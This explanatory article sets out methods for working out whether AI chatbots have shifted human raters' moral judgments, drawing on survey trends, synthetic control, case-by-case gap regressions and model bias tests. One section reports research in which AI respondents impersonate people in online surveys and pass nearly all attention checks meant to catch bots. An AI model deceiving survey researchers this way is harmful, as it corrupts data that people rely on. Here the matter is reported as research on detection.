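The years around ChatGPT's release were unusual. Strimling and colleagues published forecasts for the 2020 GSS before its data came out, but the pandemic delayed the survey into 2021. By then, Americans had seen both the protests over the police killing of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol. Opinion typically moved 5.7 points between 2018 and 2021, more than it had over the four years to 2018. Some of the largest shifts were on whether people who call for a military takeover should be allowed to speak in public. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion.

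### When the survey itself changes

The pandemic also changed how the GSS collects answers. Interviewers had mostly visited people at home, but in 2021 NORC, the research organisation that runs the GSS, mailed people invitations to answer online. Strimling and colleagues report that the response rate fell from 60% in 2018 to 17% in 2021. The people who responded may have differed from those who didn't, and some may have been franker online than with an interviewer. NORC warns that shifts in 2021 and 2022 may reflect the new methods as well as real changes in opinion.

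This creates measurement change and composition change in the last two readings before ChatGPT, which matter most to the forecast. A developer could end its series in 2018, but it would then have to forecast eight years ahead. It could also try to continue the old series using only people who answered an interviewer. In 2022, the GSS used in-person interviews, web forms and some telephone calls. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* supplies separate weights for web respondents and for everyone else in 2022 and 2024. These weights make each group match the same population totals, but they can't correct for traits the survey didn't record. In part of the 2022 survey, interviewers approached only households that hadn't answered online, so the people they reached were not a cross-section of the public. NORC advises users to check whether results differ by how people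 answered.

Smaller changes to a question can matter too. NORC's *GSS Grid and Volunteered Response Experiments* says researchers can reasonably combine answers from two layouts of a question about abortion. It urges more caution with questions, including one about marijuana, whose new version lists an answer that people previously had to volunteer.

Other countries have the same problem. Penker, Eder and Hadler (2025), in *From Face-to-Face to Push-to-Web*, describe how Austria's social survey moved to the web and note that many national and international programmes have been making similar changes. Gallup still interviews people by telephone, which makes its recent results easier to compare with its older ones. But a change in wording breaks its series, since for most years up to 2008 the question referred to "homosexual behavior" or "homosexual relations".

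### Broad questions and unusual raters

A survey question usually covers a whole category of conduct, while a rater judges one act in its circumstances. Someone may have come to accept gay relationships in general and still object to a man who hides his boyfriend from his wife. The national trend would then overstate how much that person's verdict on the case can be expected to change. The developer can partly check this by giving raters the survey question along with the cases. If raters who answer the question more leniently don't also judge the corresponding case more leniently, the question is probably a poor match for the case.

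Raters also differ from the public in ways that affect the trend. In 2026, Gallup found that 81% of adults under 35 accepted gay and lesbian relations, compared with 48% of those aged 55 and over. The changes differed too, at least between parties. If 60% of raters were Democrats, 30% independents and 10% Republicans, and each group had changed as it did nationally since 2022, the raters' acceptance would have fallen by

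0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 21 = 4.5 points

while the national figure fell by 9. The developer should therefore weight the survey trends to resemble its raters, much as it reweighted the raters themselves. This requires knowing the raters' politics as well as their age and education. It also makes the forecast less precise, because each group in a survey of 1,000 people is small. With enough earlier ratings, the developer could choose a mix of survey series that tracked its raters before 2022, a method known as synthetic control.

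### Why later surveys are not free of AI

It may seem simpler to subtract the change that surveys actually recorded between 2021 and 2026 and skip the forecast. That would capture political events such as the backlash among Republicans. But the public uses chatbots too, so the recorded change includes any effect that AI has had on the public:

raters' change − public's change = AI effect on raters − AI effect on the public

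Suppose organic change was 3 points among both raters and the public, and AI added 2 points among raters and 1 point among the public. The total rise would be 5 points among raters and 4 points in surveys of the public. Subtracting 4 from 5 would leave 1 point, half of AI's true effect on raters.

The subtraction can still give a lower limit on AI's effect, provided that AI moved both groups in the same direction. If national acceptance on the matching questions had fallen by 2 points since 2021 while the raters' acceptance rose by 5, then on the same assumptions AI's effect on the raters would be at least 7 points, more than the rise itself. A national fall is a real possibility, since Gallup's *Moral Issues* describes a long liberal shift on many issues, with signs of levelling off in recent years. The developer should report both the forecast and the subtraction, because the forecast misses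 recent political events and the subtraction hides part of AI's effect.

### Answers written by AI

AI can also distort a survey by answering it. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that kept a consistent identity throughout a survey. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. This shows that current checks can fail, but Westwood acknowledges that nobody has a precise measure of how often people use such systems in real surveys.

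Estimates of AI use in surveys range from under 1% to almost half, largely because researchers count different things. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory repeatedly saw signs of AI, such as a remark that the respondent doesn't feel confusion the way humans do, in up to 45% of submissions. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of people said they had used AI for written answers. In both cases, most of these respondents were probably people who got help from a chatbot, and they may still have chosen their own answers to questions about morality.

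A later study looked for surveys that AI had completed on its own. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that they looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of chatbots. But Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool. The participants also had high approval ratings, so the rate among all workers could be higher.

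Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a survey platform for months without being caught. This fairly limits Westwood's result, though one of the reply's writers works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. The team behind *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* has conceded that the signs it attributed to bots in its own Prolific data were not sufficient evidence of them, but maintains that the risk is real.

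AI-assisted survey responses may become harder to detect. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily catch simple AI use but do little better than chance against AI agents that imitate a whole respondent. Combining several traces of the agents' behaviour improved detection, although an agent with the right instructions can avoid leaving any single trace.

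Even a small share of AI answers could matter when the remainder is only 2 points. If AI supplied 5% of the answers to an online survey and accepted 60% of the items, while people accepted 40%, the average would rise by 1 point without anyone changing their mind. The developer can mostly avoid this by using surveys that choose people at random by address or telephone number, as the GSS and Gallup do. Westwood considers such surveys likely to be immune. A GSS respondent at home could still ask a chatbot for an answer, so a telephone or in-person interview is safer.

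### Can a theory predict organic change?

A theory that predicted moral change without relying on past opinion would help with topics that no survey covers. The best-tested candidate is the moral argument theory. As Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) explain it in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, liberals and conservatives both respond to arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, while arguments about purity, loyalty or authority mainly persuade conservatives. In most debates, one side can make more use of the arguments that appeal to both groups. People who hear both sides will switch to that side more often than away from it, so its view gradually spreads.

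To measure this *argument advantage*, researchers show people a moral question and ask which kinds of argument support each answer. If someone says that harm and fairness support "yes" and only liberty supports "no", the advantage of "yes" is

2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25

The researchers average these scores over about 100 people per question. Liberals and conservatives give very similar scores (a correlation of 0.92), which suggests that the scores don't simply reflect which answer people prefer.

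Strimling and colleagues turned the scores into forecasts with the formula

logit(future share) = logit(current share) + 0.24 × argument advantage × years

where logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which keeps the forecast between 0% and 100%. They estimated the 0.24 from past GSS trends. For a view that 40% of people hold, with an advantage of 0.1, the formula predicts 42.9% after five years. That is a rise of about 3 points, the same as the survey trend predicts in the running example.

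The theory's forecasts of 2018 opinion, made from data up to 2010, were typically off by 4.5 points, compared with 5.3 for projecting trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* also reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trends on 35 policies. But people judged the arguments after most of these changes had happened, so a view's success may have made the arguments for it seem more relevant.

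The 2021 forecasts avoid that problem because Strimling and colleagues published them in advance. Their typical error was 5.4 points, only slightly smaller than the 5.7 points from assuming no change, and no smaller than the error from projecting past trends. The forecasts were right about the direction of change for 68% of 60 questions, compared with 60% for past trends, and explained 13% of the variation in how much opinion changed. When the researchers left out 14 questions connected to the Floyd protests and the Capitol attack, the forecasts were right about direction for 76% of questions and explained 39% of the variation. They chose this exclusion after seeing the results, so the higher figures are weaker evidence. A developer also can't know in advance which topics the next event will affect.

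The theory's successes in 2021 included questions about homosexuality, where its predictions typically missed by about 2 points. Two years later, acceptance of gay and lesbian relations in Gallup's poll had fallen 7 points from its peak. The theory isn't meant to predict the effects of political campaigns, and its supporters expect those effects to fade over time. If they are right, the theory could still be sound over decades, but the developer needs a five-year forecast.

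The developer could have people score the arguments for each of its 400 cases, including those without a matching survey question. But the figure of 0.24 comes from issues that Americans argue about in public. People rarely hear arguments about whether a manager should promote a cousin, so opinion on such cases may change more slowly than the formula predicts.

The direction of change also isn't enough to separate organic change from AI's effect. If chatbots mostly argue from harm and fairness, they would push people towards the views that the theory already predicts will spread. Eriksson and colleagues found that liberals who discuss politics more often have more liberal moral opinions than other liberals, with little such difference among conservatives. If conversations with a chatbot work like other discussions, AI could speed up a change that was already under way.

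## Testing whether raters moved towards the model

In the invented example, AI accounted for 3 of the 5 points according to the comparison of heavy and light AI users, and the survey forecast left 2 points unexplained. Both figures are averages over all 400 cases, and an average can rise for many reasons. But if a chatbot changed the raters' verdicts, the change should also vary from case to case, depending on the chatbot's own verdicts.

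Suppose the chatbot is more lenient than the 2021 raters about white lies, agrees with them about nepotism, and is stricter about reading a partner's messages. If it influenced raters, they should become more accepting of white lies, change little on nepotism, and become less accepting of reading messages. These changes should be largest among the raters who used that chatbot most, and should appear only after its release. A *signature* is a pattern of judgments that is distinctive of a model and that raters would be unlikely to develop without it. A court ruling or a war might change opinion on some of the same subjects, but those changes probably wouldn't match the chatbot's disagreements with the 2021 raters across hundreds of cases.

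### A precedent from spoken language

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, ran a test like this on words. They wanted to know whether people had started to use ChatGPT's favourite words in conversation, and the latest version of their study covers podcasts up to April 2026. To find those words, they had GPT models edit scientific abstracts written by people, and gave each word a score:

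score = ln(odds that an edited abstract contains the word) − ln(odds that an original contains it)

"Delve" scored above 4, which means editing multiplied its odds more than fiftyfold. The researchers then counted words in 824,634 podcast episodes. They used only episodes that their software classified as unscripted conversation, because a script can contain text pasted from a chatbot.

They also needed to know how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. For this they used synthetic control, predicting the word's use from a weighted mix of other words:

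1. They removed the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since people who say "delve" more may say "explore" less. They also removed words that GPT models clearly favoured or avoided.
2. From the rest, they chose the 100 words whose use had moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release.
3. They gave each of these words a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted average followed "delve" as closely as possible over those six years.
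4. They kept the same weights after the release. The weighted average became the prediction for "delve" without ChatGPT, and the gap between actual and predicted use became the estimated effect.

In an invented example, a word appears in 10, 12 and 14 of every 1,000 episodes in the three years before the release. One comparison word appears in 8, 12 and 16, and another in 12 each year. Giving each comparison word a weight of one half reproduces 10, 12 and 14 exactly. If the comparison words later appear in 18 and 12 of every 1,000 episodes, the same weights give a prediction of 15. An actual figure of 21.6 would be 44% above that prediction.

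The researchers found that people in science and technology podcasts used "delve" 44% more than predicted 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. The excess was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts. People in sports podcasts used the word slightly less than predicted. As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the analysis with each of the 100 comparison words in place of "delve", and none showed as large a rise.

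A single word could rise by coincidence, so the researchers repeated the analysis for 3,535 words. Of the 36 with the highest scores, 28 rose relative to their predictions. On average, the growth of these 36 words sped up by about 7% a year after the release, compared with 3% for the top tenth of all words. The words that ChatGPT avoids didn't become correspondingly rarer. If moral influence is similarly one-sided, a developer should look separately at cases where the chatbot is more lenient than raters and those where it is stricter.

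ChatGPT might also have picked up words that were already becoming fashionable. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates in 28 earlier months, all at least 18 months before the real one. The average change in growth for the 36 words was close to zero at the false dates and about 8% a year at the real one. The change was largest, at about 10%, for a date in September 2023, which suggests that the words took some time to spread.

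Some of the effect later reversed. Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. In the last six months of data, it was 15% below the prediction in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample. By then, many people had learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. GPT-5 makes "delve" rarer when it edits an abstract. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their predictions. A researcher who compared only 2022 with 2026 would have missed the rise in "delve". Similarly, a developer with ratings from only 2021 and 2026 could miss a temporary change in moral judgment.

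The podcast data don't show who had used ChatGPT, so the researchers added an experiment with 496 people. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 of them had noticed anything about its vocabulary. So a conversation with a chatbot can change how people speak a few minutes later. But moral verdicts may not spread as easily as words, because a new verdict may conflict with a person's other beliefs in a way that saying "mug" instead of "cup" doesn't.

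### From words to verdicts

Most parts of the speech study have an equivalent in moral ratings, although each is harder to obtain.

| In the speech study | For moral ratings | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A word's score | The gap between the chatbot's verdict and the 2021 raters' | The chatbot's verdict can change with the wording of the question |
| Unscripted speech | Device-free sessions | Supervision is expensive, so there are fewer ratings |
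| Words that GPT models neither favour nor avoid | Cases on which the chatbot and the 2021 raters agreed | An argument about one case can change verdicts on others |
| 3,535 words | 400 anchor items | Chance matters more with fewer items |
| Six years of monthly data before the release | One round of ratings in 2021 | There is too little history to choose weights |

The last difficulty rules out synthetic control for the developer's own ratings. With only one earlier reading, many mixes of cases would match a case's 2021 percentage exactly, and the developer couldn't tell which mix would have kept matching it. A company that had given raters the same cases every month since 2017 could use the method. With only two rounds, the developer can instead compare the cases with each other.

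### Testing the ratings case by case

The developer first asks the chatbot to judge each case many times and records how often it answers "acceptable". The prompt should match what the raters saw. For *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet the same wording, options and rating scale that people had received earlier. If a model refused to answer, they sent a standard message asking it to choose one of the options.

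For each case, the developer then calculates

gap = chatbot's percentage − raters' percentage in 2021

and fits a line through all 400 cases:

change from 2021 to 2026 = *a* + *b* × gap

Here *a* is the expected change in a case where the chatbot and the 2021 raters agreed. The slope *b* is the share of the gap that raters closed. In the running example, suppose that *a* is 3 points and *b* is 0.10. Three of the cases might look like this:

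| Case | Raters, 2021 | Chatbot | Gap | Expected change | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a white lie about a gift | 50% | 90% | 40 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 57% |
| Promoting a cousin | 30% | 30% | 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 33% |
| Reading a partner's messages | 40% | 20% | −20 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 41% |

Acceptance rises in all three cases, but it rises less in the third, where the chatbot is stricter than the raters. This smaller rise is the sign that the chatbot influenced them.

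Suppose the chatbot accepts 60% of the cases on average, which is 20 points more than the 2021 raters did. The line then gives an average rise of 3 + 0.10 × 20 = 5 points, of which 2 points follow the chatbot's verdicts. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 25 points and the changes scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the slope is

10 / (25 × √400) = 0.02

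and the slope lies between about 0.06 and 0.14. Opinions on related cases tend to move together, so the real margin is probably wider. The developer can estimate it by resampling whole topics instead of single cases.

It should also fit the line separately for heavy and light users. These invented slopes are consistent with the group averages from the earlier comparison:

| | Average change | Slope | Part that follows the chatbot's verdicts | Rest of the change |
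|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 7 | 0.150 | 3 | 4 |
| Light users | 2 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Difference | 5 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Comparing heavy and light users gave an estimated AI effect of 5 points on heavy users. Half of that, 2.5 points, now has stronger support because it is largest where the chatbot disagreed most with the 2021 raters. The other half appears even where the chatbot and those raters agreed. AI may have made heavy users more lenient in general, or they may have been growing more lenient anyway. If the developer counts only the first half, AI accounts for 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 of the pool's 5 points. The small slope among light users could come from chance, spillover or a trend that both groups share.

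### A false slope from noise in the baseline

The 2021 percentage is part of both the gap and the change, which creates a slope even if AI had no influence. This is another form of regression to the mean. Suppose that 40% of all possible raters would have accepted a case in 2021, but by chance only 35% of those who judged it did. If the chatbot accepts it 60% of the time, the measured gap is 25 points instead of 20. In 2026, a new set of verdicts gives 40%. Raters seem to have moved 5 points towards the chatbot, although nobody changed their mind.

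If the developer calculates both quantities from the same 2021 ratings, the size of the false slope is

variance of the noise / variance of the gap

With about 100 verdicts per case, the noise has a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the gap has a standard deviation of 25, the false slope is 25/625 = 0.04. The noise also blurs the real differences between cases, which shrinks the true slope by 4%. A true slope of 0.10 would therefore appear as

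0.96 × 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.136

and the developer would attribute 2.7 points to the chatbot's verdicts instead of 2. With only a dozen verdicts per case, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 14 points and the false slope would be about 0.25, far larger than the true one.

The developer can remove the false slope by randomly splitting the 2021 raters into two halves, then using one half to calculate the change and the other to calculate the gap. Chance errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so they no longer push the gap and the change in the same direction.

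A percentage based on half the verdicts has twice the noise variance. In the example, the noise variance rises from 25 to 50, which raises the variance of the gap from 625 to 650. Real differences account for 600 of that, so the estimated slope is 0.10 × 600/650 = 0.092, slightly too small. The correlation between the gaps from the two halves is also 600/650, or 0.92, so the developer can calculate it and divide the slope by it to get back to 0.10. The developer should then swap the halves, repeat the calculation and average the two results to use all the data.

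Splitting the baseline doesn't correct for careless answers, which pull percentages towards 50%. In cases where the chatbot's verdicts are also closer to the middle than the raters' were, carelessness would look like influence. The developer can check for this by comparing cases that had about the same acceptance in 2021 but on which the chatbot gives different verdicts, since carelessness should affect those cases equally.

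### When the model follows people

Even a correctly estimated slope doesn't prove that the model influenced the raters, because people's opinions may have changed first and then shaped the model. Developers train chatbots on human writing and ratings, so a chatbot released in 2025 can reflect changes in opinion that took place after 2021.

Suppose that acceptance of a case rises from 40% in 2021 to 50% in 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI, and a developer then trains a model on writing from 2024. If the model accepts the case 50% of the time, both the model and the raters are 10 points above the 2021 baseline. If the same thing happened in every case, the slope would be 1, just as it would be if raters had adopted all of the model's views, even if none of them had ever used a chatbot.

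Models also reproduce habits of moral judgment that people had before AI. In *A moral Turing test*, two early OpenAI models, like people, accepted a harmful act more readily when the harm was impersonal, such as diverting a trolley, than when it was personal, such as pushing someone. A rater who judges this way needn't have learned it from AI.

Comparing the slopes of heavy and light users removes only trends that both groups share. Heavy users are younger on average, and if younger people also write much of the text that models learn from, the models and the heavy users could both reflect the same change in young people's opinions.

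Ratings from before ChatGPT can show whether such a trend already existed. With ratings from 2019, the developer could fit the line to the change from 2019 to 2021, measuring the gap between the 2019 ratings and the chatbot's later verdicts. AI can't have caused a slope in those years. But like the earlier check for parallel trends, this one could easily miss a moderate trend, because a margin of 0.04 over two years becomes 0.10 over five, which is as large as the slope the developer wants to explain.

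### Feedback loops and model updates

People and an AI can also influence each other. Qiu and colleagues model this as one AI and *N* − 1 people trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes imperfect measurements and hears the AI's estimate, which the AI forms from what people report. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means that the listener accepts the other's stated confidence without adjusting it.

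Hearing their own opinions back from the AI makes people more confident without giving them new evidence. This extra confidence passes from the AI to all the people and back again, and each round trip multiplies it by

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the product is greater than 1, the extra confidence keeps growing until new measurements hardly matter, and the group settles on a wrong answer. If it is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the right one. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1. Qiu and colleagues point out that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so having many users doesn't guarantee that the group will settle on a wrong answer. Their model also assumes that people never talk to each other and that there is a correct answer to measure, which a moral question may not have.

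If such a loop exists, people's ideas should become more alike. The researchers looked for this in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and selected the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They arranged the concepts in a tree, with related ones on nearby branches, and used it to calculate a diversity score from 0 (all concepts identical) to 1 (all unrelated).

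To connect changes in diversity to the models, they used a *regression kink design*, which looks for a sudden bend in a trend. In its simplest form,

diversity = *a* + *b* × time + *c* × time since the update

where the last term is zero before the update and *c* measures the bend. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a bend at the moment when the website switched to a new model version suggests that the switch caused it.

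On the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three version switches with enough data. Other results were less clear:

- Over the whole period, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.
- For the last GPT-3.5 update, several alternative measures showed no clear effect, and one pointed towards more diversity.
- Among the 1% most active users, all six versions of the analysis linked updates to lower diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

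Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Other events around the time of an update could have affected the trend, and people might use a new version for different tasks. The study also measures the topics people raise, which can change while their moral verdicts stay the same. Users could all ask about abortion and disagree completely, or ask about many different subjects and accept the chatbot's verdict on each.

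A developer that collected verdicts often enough could apply a kink design to them. It could include a few anchor items in raters' ordinary work every week, then look for bends in the trends of their verdicts after an update to the chatbot they use. Cases on which the old and new versions disagree would be the most informative. If the new version is stricter about one case and more lenient about another, its influence should bend the two trends in opposite directions, which a gradual trend in public opinion wouldn't do.

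### Biases that people don't share

Researchers can also separate AI influence from organic change by looking for habits that models have and people lack. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. Both preferred doing nothing to acting, but the models' preference was stronger. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, so reversing the wording could reverse their advice.

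404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for this second bias. In dilemmas based on Reddit posts, reversing the question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

This bias seems to come from the extra training companies use to turn a language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the version without that training had neither. A habit that a model didn't learn from ordinary human writing is better evidence that the model influenced raters, because people are less likely to develop it on their own.

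The developer could randomly ask half of its raters "Should he tell her?" and the other half "Should he keep it from her?". If heavy chatbot users answered "no" more often than light users did, whichever question they were asked, that would be hard to explain as a change in moral opinion. The 2021 form probably used only one wording, so the developer would have to compare the groups in 2026 without a baseline.

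The effect would also be small. If the chatbot's bias was 20 points and heavy users had moved a tenth of the way towards it from 4.6 points, their bias would have grown by only 1.5 points. A comparison of two equally sized groups would need more than 130,000 independent verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and 1,000 raters judging 40 cases each would supply 40,000.

Finding no such bias wouldn't show that AI had no influence, because someone can adopt a chatbot's view of one dilemma without acquiring a habit of saying "no". One of the researchers told Dolan that they hadn't tested whether the biased advice changes people's judgments.

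The biases also differ a lot between models. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two forms. In one dilemma, a friend wants to put an injured deer out of its misery. The model has to decide whether to give him permission in the first form, and whether to stop him as he is about to do it in the second. Answering "no" both times means choosing inaction, even though the deer lives in the first case and dies in the second.

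The models did this in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. Larger models did it less than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate fell from 49% in a smaller Llama 3.1 model to 11% in a larger one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest rate, often leaned towards action instead, answering "yes" to both forms in 23% of the dilemmas. These rates are probably higher than a developer would find in ordinary cases, because the researchers chose dilemmas that divide schools of moral philosophy. The eight models averaged about 30% on the chosen dilemmas and 12% on a sample of the rejected ones.

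Not all models share the tendency to answer "no" either. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of Cheung and colleagues' paper, names GPT-4o as an exception. A developer therefore has to test for the biases of the models its raters used.

### Differences between models

When two chatbots disagree about a case, a trend that all raters share can't carry one group of users towards the first chatbot and the other group towards the second. In an invented example, chatbot A is more lenient than chatbot B on 80 cases, and B is more lenient than A on another 80. Acceptance changes as follows:

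| | 80 cases where A is more lenient | 80 cases where B is more lenient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of A | +7 points | +3 points | +5 points |
| Users of B | +3 points | +7 points | +5 points |

The two groups' judgments changed by the same amount on average, so comparing averages would not show whether the chatbots had an effect. But each group moved further on cases where its own chatbot was more lenient than the other group's. People choose their chatbots, so the groups may differ in age, work or politics. Those differences could produce this result without AI only if they matched the disagreements between the two chatbots.

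Models disagree on moral questions. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models on ethical dilemmas involving protected characteristics in 50,400 trials and found that the models' preferences depended on the type of model and the dilemma. But an apparent disagreement can come from the wording of a question. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, GPT-4o answered that one should divert the trolley in 41.5% of trials, compared with 99.2% for o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

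In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with several wordings. When he asked GPT-4o "Should I pull the lever?", it often refused to answer or avoided a clear verdict, and in one round it answered yes only 14% of the time. When he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes 99% of the time, about as often as the reasoning models. The models still differed clearly on whether to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. When he described the situation in full, GPT-4o never approved, while two reasoning models approved in 43% and 71% of trials.

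*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The developer should therefore ask each model about every case in several wordings, count refusals separately, and rely mainly on cases where the verdict stays the same. Random errors in a model's verdict affect the gap but not the raters' change, so they make the slope smaller rather than create a false one.

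### Archived versions

Older model versions can help separate AI's influence on raters from the influence of people's changing opinions on models. A version trained only on material produced before 2022 can't reflect later changes in opinion, so a shift in raters' judgments towards its verdicts after 2022 is better evidence of AI influence than a shift towards those of a model trained in 2025.

The older version could still have learned views that were already spreading. If the moral argument theory is right, a model trained on the arguments for such a view might reflect it before most people hold it. Raters would then move towards the model's verdicts even if they never used it.

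Old verdicts are also hard to recover. Himmelreich couldn't retest o1-mini because OpenAI had withdrawn it. He could still use the same dated version of GPT-4o as the original study, but its answers weren't stable. It answered yes to the trolley question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later. He suspects that OpenAI had changed the safety filters around the model.

Whenever a major chatbot changes, a developer should therefore save the answers themselves, along with the date, the exact wording and any code that identifies the provider's system. For the versions that raters used in 2023 or 2024, it may have to rely on answers that other researchers saved, probably to different cases.

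### Many models, weaker signatures

Yakura and colleagues could trace ChatGPT's vocabulary partly because millions of people used the same model, GPT-3.5, for about 18 months. People now use chatbots from several companies, which often replace their models.

Mixing models weakens a signature because their peculiarities partly cancel. Suppose that each model's verdicts depart from what all the models have in common by a standard deviation of 20 points, and that these departures are unrelated. For a rater who has used nine models equally, the average departure has a standard deviation of

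20 / √9 = 6.7 points

A slope's margin of error grows as the spread of the gaps shrinks. If the developer relies only on the models' peculiarities, the margin is three times as wide with nine models as with one, and the developer would need nine times as many cases to compensate. A shift towards what the models have in common is easier to detect, but it is also harder to distinguish from organic change, because much of what they share comes from human writing.

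Updates can also hide influence by reversing its direction. If one version made raters more lenient about a case in 2024 and its replacement made them stricter in 2025, their ratings in 2021 and 2026 might be the same.

The developer can recover some of the lost precision by calculating a separate gap for each rater:

rater's gap = sum over models of (share of the rater's AI use × model's percentage) − raters' percentage in 2021

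A rater who mostly used one model then has a gap close to that model's, so gaps vary between raters as well as between cases. This requires a record of which models each rater used and when, and each model's saved verdicts. Even that record is incomplete if the chatbots remember their users, because two people who use the same version may get different answers to the same moral question.

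## Reaching a verdict and acting on it

The developer in the invented example now has several estimates to weigh. They cover different people and periods, and each could be wrong for different reasons.

| Method | Result | What the figure describes | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the old cases again | 5 points | The rise in the pool's average since 2021, whatever the cause | Raters who left may have changed by a different amount |
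| Comparing heavy and light AI users | 1.8 to 4 points | AI's part of that rise | Heavy users may have been changing faster for other reasons |
| Projecting survey trends | 2 ± 3.6 points | The part of the rise that earlier trends don't predict | Public opinion may have changed course after 2021 |
| Offering free access at random | 5 ± 4.7 points | The effect on each person who started using AI because of the offer | Only a fifth of the raters changed their AI use, so chance matters a lot |

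### Why an average would mislead

Averaging the last three results would give a number that doesn't apply to any group of raters. The random-offer result applies only to people who took up AI because of the offer, while the other two are averages over the whole pool, including raters who barely use AI.

Heavy users make up 60% of the pool, so the developer could convert the trial's result:

0.6 × 5 = 3 points, with a margin of 0.6 × 4.7 = 2.8

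That falls inside the range from the group comparison, which is mildly reassuring. But the conversion assumes that a few months of exposure affected the new users as much as five years affected people who chose to use AI.

The ranges also reflect different kinds of uncertainty. The trial's margin covers chance variation, while the range from 1.8 to 4 comes from different assumptions about trends and spillover. The survey remainder isn't strictly an estimate of AI's effect, since it includes the effect of anything new that moved opinion after 2021.

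For AI to have had no effect, heavy users would have to have become 5 points more lenient than light users for some other reason, and the trial's result would have to be a fluke. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the trial's, in either direction, only about 4% of the time. A political campaign or a difference in age could explain the gap between heavy and light users, but not the trial's result.

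A method adds less evidence when it shares a weakness with another. The case-by-case test found that 1.5 of the 5 points followed the chatbot's own verdicts, but it compared heavy and light users, as the other method did, so a trend among younger people could have skewed both results.

Some flaws make the estimated size of an effect wrong without casting doubt on whether AI had an effect. If the free subscription also led existing users to use AI more, the estimate of 5 points per new user is too high. But that extra use could have changed the ratings only if AI affects judgment.

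The developer can conclude that AI probably contributed to the rise, but not how much. The survey forecast is too imprecise to change this conclusion much.

### Turning the evidence into a probability

To decide what to do, the developer needs a rough probability that AI had an effect. It can compare two claims, both chosen before seeing the results: that AI had no effect, or that it made each heavy user accept 3 points more of the cases, which is 1.8 points for the pool. If errors follow a bell curve, a result *x* favours a claimed effect *m* over no effect by the ratio

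exp{[*x*² − (*x* − *m*)²] / (2 × SE²)}

where SE is the standard error, about half the margin. For the trial, this is

exp[(5² − 2²) / (2 × 2.4²)] = 6.2

and for the survey remainder it is

exp[(2² − 0.2²) / (2 × 1.8²)] = 1.8

The two methods use separate data, so the developer can multiply their ratios, which gives about 11. If the developer started with a 20% probability of an AI effect, or odds of 1 to 4, the odds are now 11 to 4, which is a probability of 73%. If it started at 50%, the probability would now be 92%.

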